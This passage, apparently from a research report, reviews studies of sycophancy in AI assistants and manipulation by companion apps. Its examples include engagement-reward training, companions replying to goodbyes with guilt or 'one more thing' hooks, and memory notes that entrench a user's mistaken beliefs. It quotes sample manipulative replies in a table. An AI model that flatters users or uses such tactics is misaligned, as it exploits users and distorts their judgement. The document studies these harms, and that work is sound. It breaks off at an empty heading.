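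OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it already used for correctness, safety and other qualities. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which stored memories made sycophancy worse. An evaluator who used feature ablation to test each change against the old model could therefore have approved them all and missed their combined effect.

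Before launch, the update generally did well in automated tests of capability and behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some expert testers, who chat informally with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror the user, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns.

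The A/B test was also poorly suited to this problem because it measured approval, and the more sycophantic version was likely to receive more of it. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

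User preferences had shaped GPT-4o beyond this one update. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes much of the model's popularity to training on the replies people chose in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that such training mostly changes how a model talks, which would explain why capability tests detect so little of its effect.

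### What companies have disclosed since

Meta has described its training in more detail than most companies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live users. Giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, and the model's tone became "more positive and bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

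When strongly rewarded for hearts, the model also started adding phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so an affectionate goodbye is a good way to get one. A reward for continued conversation would instead have encouraged replies that delay the goodbye. The habits a model acquires depend on what people are doing when they give the signal, so an evaluator who knows which signal a company uses can make a fair guess at which habits to look for.

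The most recent of these accounts, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was to increase engagement. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a model that predicted their choices supplied the main reward. Two other models, which helped select the training examples, predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Meta released eight of the versions to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and compared each with a baseline for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on the company's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth.

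Nie and colleagues say they aimed for engagement because a social conversation, unlike a mathematics problem, has no correct answer to check. They discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long or decorated replies. They also had annotators flag recurring stock phrases, and they filtered the data for safety and privacy. But a seven-day test can't detect harm that takes a month to develop, so such harm doesn't affect which version wins.

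For general-purpose assistants, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's published instructions to Claude describe how the models should behave, but do not specify how much weight user ratings carry in training. Commercial pressure to use such ratings persists. The Associated Press reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a "code red" memo that ChatGPT needed better personalisation, among other things. The *Wall Street Journal* article connects that memo with the same kind of user signals.

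### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Evaluators can see these incentives unusually clearly when a user says goodbye, because the user has just said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by measuring how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in 11.5% on Flourish, a wellness companion. In the longest conversations, the share passed 50%.

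They then audited six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers independently coded whether each reply used an emotionally manipulative tactic.

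The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The headline figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) is the average for the five apps that used the tactics. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its company had openly trained for longer conversations two years earlier. Knowing that a company optimises for engagement is evidently not enough to predict how its product responds when a user says goodbye. The audit also can't show where the tactics came from. They might result from training, hidden instructions or the way users wrote the characters, since several of these apps host user-created characters. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing, but with only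 one such app in the sample, nobody can tell whether that focus is the reason.

The rates apply only to conversations in which someone says goodbye. If people said goodbye on the five apps as often as on Flourish or Cleverbot, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would include one of these replies. Among the longest conversations, the share would be closer to 20%, so the heaviest users would see these replies most often.

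### What the replies do to people who are leaving

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies, imagined they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines both experiments with the audit. Some replies in the audit fell into more than one category.

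| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Mean messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
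| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect, from 0.23 messages to 3.60, as a 14-fold increase. The multiple is large partly because hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral farewell. The same tactic kept people chatting for an average of 98 seconds instead of 16.

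The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, to find out which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic, which withholds something to prompt the user to ask for it. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not extra time, which suggests that angry users protested in short bursts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

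This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the researchers could randomise the replies people read but not how people felt. A follow-up with 1,160 people gives firmer support. Those who read "one more thing" rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who read a neutral farewell. Both groups reported about the same enjoyment. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a bond built up over time.

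Many people were also polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so courteously or otherwise softened their exit. Just after Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST".

Only three of the tactics significantly raised the intention to quit: restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond. "You're leaving already?" and "one more thing" had no detectable effect on it. Readers rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to complain about the app. The tactic that held people longest was therefore also among the least risky for the company. It would do well in an A/B test that counted messages, and a check on whether users planned to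 quit would not flag it. Most safety reviewers would reject a reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm, but they would be less likely to reject "one more thing" than any other reply in the table.

An important limitation of these experiments is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Nobody was therefore staying up too late or keeping a friend waiting, and an extra minute or so did them little harm. De Freitas and colleagues leave it to future research to study how such replies affect adolescents and people who receive them every night.

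### What agreement does to people's judgement

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can change what people decide as well as how long they use an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models date from 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

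Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one side or the other. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

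| Experiment | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the mean after agreement minus the mean after criticism. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but they still rated themselves about 25% higher on feeling right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair after agreement. Participants who received criticism also admitted fault or apologised more often when they wrote to the other person (75% compared with 50%). Telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

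People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness, which people stated after a single conversation and which is much weaker than emotional dependence. The results still show how a company that trains on ratings could increase sycophancy without intending to.

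An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that one model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.04 points is therefore between an assistant that always endorses and one that always condemns, so we can't tell how much of it comes from undue reassurance and how much from undue blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

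Unlike the imagined disputes, the conflicts in the live chat came with no outside verdict that the person had behaved badly. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The live experiment therefore shows convincingly that an assistant's stance affects people's judgement, but less clearly that agreement made their judgement worse. A better comparison would be with an assistant that asks for the other person's side before giving a view. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as one reason for the effect.

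In the invented example from the first section, the assistant told a woman that wanting a quiet night was reasonable. That was true, and one such reply would hardly matter. These experiments make it plausible that a series of such replies could change how she sees her friends, but they measured people's intentions right after one exchange and did not follow anyone for a month.

### Telling a useful question from a hook

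Designers can fairly object that warmth and follow-up questions often make an assistant helpful. A person in distress may say more to a kind listener, and a good adviser asks questions before giving advice. A rule against warmth and follow-up questions would remove this help along with the tactics meant to prolong use.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote agreeing and critical replies in two styles, one friendly and informal, the other neutral and machine-like. The friendly style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not strengthen the effect of agreement. A company could therefore probably keep a warm tone while training its model to disagree more often. However, participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute, and warmth from the same companion every evening might have effects that a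 single friendly reply does not.

Questions need a different test, which is whether the assistant needs the answer to do the task. Suppose someone asks for help with a resignation letter. If the assistant asks, "How much notice does your contract require?", it is requesting a fact it doesn't have and needs for the letter. But if it asks, "Shall I tell you the one line most people regret leaving out?", it is offering something it could have included already. Users will probably answer both questions, so researchers can't distinguish them using only a log of conversation lengths.

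An evaluator could tell the two kinds of question apart by changing the user's answer. If "one month" and "three months" lead to different letters, the question about notice affected the result. If the assistant produces the same regrettable line whether the user replies "yes", "sure" or "go on", the question only added a turn to the conversation. The evaluator could also tell the same model to finish the task without asking anything and have judges compare the letters. A useful question should lead to a better letter.

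This works less well for conversations without a task. A question such as "How did that make you feel?" may help someone think even if the answer doesn't change the assistant's next reply. Holding back details can also be considerate, since a frightened patient may not want them all at once. These cases need testing with users. Evaluators could randomly assign people to a version that asks closing questions or one that doesn't, then ask them the next day whether the conversation had helped and whether it had gone on longer than they wanted. If the questions lengthen conversations and people are glad of the extra time, the designers have a good defence for including them.

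A simpler rule could address part of the problem by barring most questions after the user says goodbye. A question in the middle of a conversation may serve what the user came for, but a user who says goodbye has already said that they want to stop. There may still be a good reason to speak up, for instance if the user has mentioned suicide or is about to leave with a wrong dose. A trial could remove all other questions after a goodbye and see whether users lose anything they value. The experiments with Jessie suggest that they would lose little enjoyment, since "one more thing" kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable.

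## Persistent memory

In the invented example from the first section, the woman told her assistant about the argument with her flatmate only once, yet a reply about her colleague a week later drew on it. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It responds only to the text it receives, known as its context. Persistent memory therefore depends on software around the model, which writes notes about the user and adds some or all of them to the context of later chats.

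### How a passing remark becomes a premise

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe a memory system as three functions, with storage between the first two:

*notes = Extract(past chats)*

*selected notes = Retrieve(new message, notes)*

*reply = Generate(new message, selected notes)*

Suppose a friend cancels on the woman and she types, "Honestly, I feel like people only call me when they need something." The assistant sympathises and adds that the friend may just be busy. During extraction, a language model reads the chat and writes short notes, one of which might be "User's friends only contact her when they need something." The note leaves out "I feel like", the cancelled plan and the assistant's more charitable explanation.

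The system then stores the note. By morning the woman feels better, but she has no reason to tell the assistant so, and nothing in later chats contradicts the note. Some systems are also more likely to keep a remark from a bad evening than one from an ordinary evening. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for companion products that moves a session summary into longer-term memory if its importance score reaches 0.5 or if the session had an emotional peak.

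Three weeks later, the woman asks whether to accept a dinner invitation. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, prompts that users extracted from the main assistants in 2025 suggest that these products usually add a fixed set of notes to every conversation. Other systems retrieve only the notes that score highest for the new message. ZifaMem uses this formula:

*score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance*

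Similarity measures how close the note is in meaning to the message, and strength depends on factors such as the note's age and how often the system has used it. With invented values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the note containing her complaint about her friends scores 0.765. A note that she enjoyed her last dinner with the same person, with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, scores 0.535. The complaint therefore ranks higher, although the dinner note is closer in meaning to her message.

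Finally, the system inserts the note into the context, and the model replies that a quiet night sounds sensible given how one-sided these friendships have been. The model has no access to that evening's conversation, and nothing in its context shows that she was upset when she called them one-sided. The reply looks sympathetic to a reviewer who reads only the question and the reply, and consistent with the notes to one who reads those too.

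### What agents choose to write down

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested the whole sequence on Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two personal agents that keep their own files about the user. They combined each agent with 16 models and ran 1,600 tasks. In each task, a simulated user makes a claim during a five-message chat and then asks three neutral questions in a new chat. The agent can carry the claim into the new chat only by writing it down.

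In one task, the user insists that people should never discard belongings and should catalogue them all, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so this is not a randomised comparison, and a model that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing only runs of the same task narrows the gap to 28.4 percentage points. Newer models did better overall, but in the latest generation of four model families, answers still failed more often in runs with a saved claim (40.8%)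 than in runs without one (16.8%).

Agents also changed claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a fact about the user's life. In 25%, the note no longer showed where the claim came from.

Whether an assistant saved a claim depended heavily on how the user presented it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims presented as signed notes but only 23% of those presented as personal opinions, and OpenClaw saved just 7% of opinions. An assistant would therefore probably not save the woman's remark on any one evening. But if she made ten such remarks in a month, and each had an independent 7% to 23% chance of being saved, the chance that at least one entered her notes would be between 52% and 93%.

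### Comparing memory on and off

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models ready-made notes, about ten per test, so the tests did not cover how notes are written. In 200 sycophancy tests, the notes included a belief or trait of the user's and the question called for an objective answer. Another 200 tested leakage, in which notes about one part of the user's life affect an answer about another. In 100 more, a good answer required the notes. An automated judge scored the replies. A model failed a sycophancy or leakage test if any of its three replies failed.

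The median failure rate was 97.8% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy but still failed 59% of those tests. A model could be good at using notes and still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the tests that required the notes, but all of the sycophancy tests.

When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the notes for five of the models, the models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy tests on average, so some of the failures with memory on would probably have happened anyway. The judge saw the notes in both conditions. When a model without notes happened to agree with the user's belief, the judge may have counted this as deferring to a note the model had never received. That would shrink the gap between the failure rates with and without notes, making memory look less harmful than it is. But the researchers had used a search program to find combinations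 of notes and questions that made models fail, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary notes.

As a check, they also replaced the notes in each of 50 sycophancy tests with notes from another test. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The models still received notes about a user, so the content of the notes, not the mere presence of a profile, caused most of the failures.

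An assistant can also use its notes about a user when they are irrelevant to the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions built from the long dialogues of 20 speakers. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Without memory, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of answers to such questions. With each of four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 78. The systems often retrieved notes even when none was relevant, and measurements inside the models showed that the models gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length.

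### Whether the notes or the model are at fault

A product without a memory system could still carry a belief forward by keeping the whole earlier chat in context. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared the two methods. They generated short chats in which a simulated user expresses a misconception, then asked models a question with a known answer. The model received either the full chat or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. Among the questions a model answered correctly with no context, the researchers counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

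On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat, compared with 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% with the memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The paper's claim of "up to 40%" more sycophancy must mean percentage points, since Claude's rate increased 25-fold.

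Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because the notes keep the user's misconception and often lose the assistant's correction. When they made the assistant in the original chat critical instead of supportive, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. With Mem0, which extracts mostly from the user's messages, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user accepted the correction during the chat, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

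They also varied the text and the surrounding instructions separately. The table shows how often the model switched on moral questions.

| Text the model received | Instructions written for memories | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Full chat | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Replacing the chat with notes added 10 to 15 points, and presenting the text as memories added 4 to 9. A company that keeps using notes could still reduce the problem by changing how it introduces them to the model.

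Results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that better extraction would not be enough. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed a user's mistaken belief 18.7% of the time without memory and 32.7% of the time with the full earlier dialogue, which is about the same rate as with the best memory systems. Keeping the full chat did help in the study by Bensal and colleagues, possibly because the assistant in those chats often corrected the user.

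With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of the errors under three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information. In tests where a user's preference conflicted with evidence, one system, A-Mem, always supplied both, but the model answered correctly only 26% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 83% correctly on the same tests, also with A-Mem, so the ability to weigh a note against evidence depends heavily on the model. Extraction may still have contributed to the errors, because a system can word a note badly when saving it and later retrieve the right note.

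### Profiles and real conversations

A test that counts all agreement as a fault can exaggerate the problem, because users are sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. The researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

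The effect was smaller in long contexts. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated science and mathematics between the profile and the message, the profile added 3.87 points. With the same amount of conversation by the same synthetic user, it added only 1.82, perhaps because the conversation already revealed much of what the profile contained. A memory note may matter most at the start of a new chat, when the model has little other information.

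Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 American students. The students used the study's chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile built from them, and asked the models about ten disputes adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

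| Model | Rate without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this may have mattered more than the information about the student. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect of a long context does not depend on information about the user. The students' conversations were real, but the disputes were not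 their own. A profile might have a different effect when it includes earlier remarks about the person the user is asking about.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

These results range from a few points to nearly 100%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Any of three replies defers to a stored belief | Notes removed | About 30% without notes, 59–100% with them |
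| Bensal and colleagues | A correct answer changes to the user's wrong one | Same chat kept in context | 5.7% to 41.2% (GPT-5.2 with Mem0, moral questions) |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The reply fails to challenge a claim that called for it | No profile | +7 points on average |
| Jain and colleagues | The reply suggests no wrongdoing | No context | Up to +45 points with a profile |
| Mao and colleagues | Any of three later answers relies on the claim (average of four measures) | Claim not saved | 35.6% to 68.1% |
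| Hu and colleagues | No single threshold; a score for appropriate use of memory | No memory | Score 26–61% lower |

The counting rule alone can change a result considerably. GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the sycophancy tests by Pulipaka and colleagues when they counted one reply per test, and 59% when they counted three. Bensal and colleagues include only questions that the model can answer correctly unaided, which excludes errors it would have made anyway. Hu and colleagues report relative changes, so they would report a fall from 80 to 40 on their scale as 50%, not 40 points.

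The test cases also differ in difficulty, and none of the studies drew its questions at random from those people ask a product with memory. A company therefore can't use any of these figures to estimate how many of its users' conversations go wrong. Comparisons within a study are more informative, such as the finding that the same model did worse when given notes from a chat than when given the chat itself.

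### What memory is good for

If an assistant has no memory, the user has to mention an allergy, a bereavement or a preferred style of answer in every new chat. In a companion product, forgetting can be hurtful, for instance if the companion cheerfully asks about a parent whose death the user discussed last week.

Fang and colleagues, whose company makes ZifaMem, compared ZifaMem's notes with the full dialogue history. With the notes, scores for emotional intelligence across four models rose by 0.42 on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.70. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its persona in 80% of tests, up from 56%, and followed users' preferences more often. An automated judge produced these scores, so they don't show that users felt better understood. They also don't show whether greater continuity strengthens attachment to a character, which would matter when weighing the benefit against dependence.

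Fang and colleagues found that Mem0 also improved on the full history and scored within five points of ZifaMem on their main measure, following the user's preferred style. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, the memory system from the same company produced the most sycophancy with GPT-5.2. An evaluator would therefore have approved or rejected it depending on whether they tested only continuity or only sycophancy.

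Notes can make answers more accurate too. When the simulated user's belief was right and the model had been wrong, the model reached the correct answer on about 87% of moral questions with notes from Mem0 and 72% with the full chat, though the margins of error are wide. Memory also means users have to repeat themselves less, but Hu and colleagues found that it made the assistant's replies to different questions more alike.

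### Changes that reduce the problem

The most promising results come from changing what the system extracts. Bensal and colleagues modified Mem0 to include the assistant's side of the chat, which cut switching on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides cut it to 12.8%. Neither change reduced accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations. However, the modified notes often merged the user's misconception and the assistant's correction into one contradictory opinion, which the system attributed to the user. The summaries had no way to update old information, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

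Retrieving fewer notes is a cruder solution. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only notes whose meaning was close enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0% to 60%, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the notes reduced leakage from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This makes sense, because a user's mistaken belief about a topic is relevant to that topic, so a relevance filter will usually let it through.

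A company can also tell the model to be careful with its notes. Xiang and colleagues found that a general warning helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when notes conflicted with evidence, at least with the full dialogue or A-Mem. But the warning lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where personalisation was appropriate. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse on average. More specific instructions seem preferable. The best prompt Pulipaka and colleagues tested told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as established facts. It struck a better balance than telling the model to ignore notes by default.

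Users can correct an agent's memory themselves, but when and how they do so matters. In the experiments by Bensal and colleagues, a user who changed their mind during the original chat largely prevented the problem. Once an agent had saved the claim, taking it back in conversation did much less. With the model MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, Mao and colleagues found that such a retraction reduced later failures from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to edit or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. Strongly instructing the agent before the first chat not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the notes afterwards. But users may not know that a note they need to delete exists, so a product would have to show them its notes when they can judge them.

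### Testing memory with people

All these experiments score replies. They make it plausible that an assistant with memory would echo the woman's belief about her friends, but they can't show whether she would become more certain of it or turn down more invitations. The study by Jain and colleagues came closest to testing memory in students' own lives, but the students only rated how well some political explanations matched their views. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to an assistant with or without memory and tracked how their lives changed.

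Such a trial could have three groups: one without memory, one with ordinary notes, and one with notes that record the user's uncertainty and the assistant's disagreement. At the start, participants would describe a conflict in their lives and say how sure they were of the other person's motives. Two months later, they would say again how sure they were and answer questions about their reliance on the assistant and contact with friends. If only ordinary notes made people more certain without good reason, the company could keep memory and change how it writes notes. If both kinds of notes did, rewording them would not be enough.

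The trial would have to run for weeks, because the assistant's memory of a new user is nearly empty and a seven-day test would compare two almost identical products. It should also enrol new users because, as with the feed algorithm on X, switching memory off for existing users may not undo its effects. A company could run such a trial at launch by withholding memory from a random group of users, called a holdback group, and measuring the long-run effect.

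Some people in the group without memory will start each chat by explaining their situation again. The woman might type out her complaint about her friends every evening, putting the same belief into the context herself. This would shrink the difference between the groups, so researchers should record what users repeat as well as what the system stores. But retelling the story would give her a chance to tell it differently, which a stored note would not.

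## Personas and relationship-seeking behaviour

Besides remembering things about the user, an assistant can have a persona, which determines whom the user seems to be talking to. In the invented example, the assistant could be called Sam, speak in the same low voice every evening and mention a dislike of office parties. The woman might then tell a friend that Sam had asked about her meeting, rather than that an app had sent her a notification.

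### How companies make a persona and keep it stable

The cheapest way for a company to give an assistant a persona is to describe the character in hidden instructions, with a name, a backstory and some rules about tone. The company can also train the model further on dialogues in the character's style, so that the style persists without instructions. The interface supplies the voice and the portrait. Users often shape the character too. Subscribers to the companion app Replika can make their companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and users can buy changes to its appearance and personality (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

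Users can easily change a persona that is set only by instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, simulated users who asked the model partway through a chat to change its manner, for instance "talk to me like we're close friends". Models given their persona by a prompt moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. An evaluator who tests a persona only as the company wrote it may therefore miss how the model behaves after a lonely user has asked it to be warmer.

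Relationship-seeking behaviour is when an assistant tries to build or deepen a personal bond with the user, such as by claiming feelings, disclosing more about "itself" over time, or expressing a need for the user's company. A persona doesn't have to behave this way, and a brisk librarian who answers the question and stops is as much a persona as Sam is.

### Counting the behaviours that signal a bond

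Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, divided human-like behaviour in text into 14 kinds that a judge can identify. These fall into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation of the user's feelings. When a simulated user mentioned anxiety at parties and asked how the model coped, one reply began, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths". The advice is sound, but the reply falsely implies that the model has a body and personal experience of coping with anxiety.

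The researchers wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, two each in friendship, life coaching, career advice and general planning. A simulated user then held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three automated judges labelled every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

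All four models showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies, and human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The opening questions invited such behaviour (one asked about the model's favourite childhood activity), so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

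For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn, so a test of single replies would have missed them. This doesn't show that the models grew more human-like as they talked. Even a behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply would first appear after the first turn in about three quarters of the five-turn conversations that contained it. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to be human-like when the previous one had been. This is better evidence of a build-up, although some topics may have prompted such replies throughout.

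To check whether their counts matched what people perceive, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. People whose chatbot was told to show many rated its human-likeness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the others, and were more likely to describe it in words that suit a person. The result supports using the 14 behaviours together as a measure of perceived human-likeness, but it can't show which of them mattered, and the experiment did not measure dependence.

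### Changing the dose

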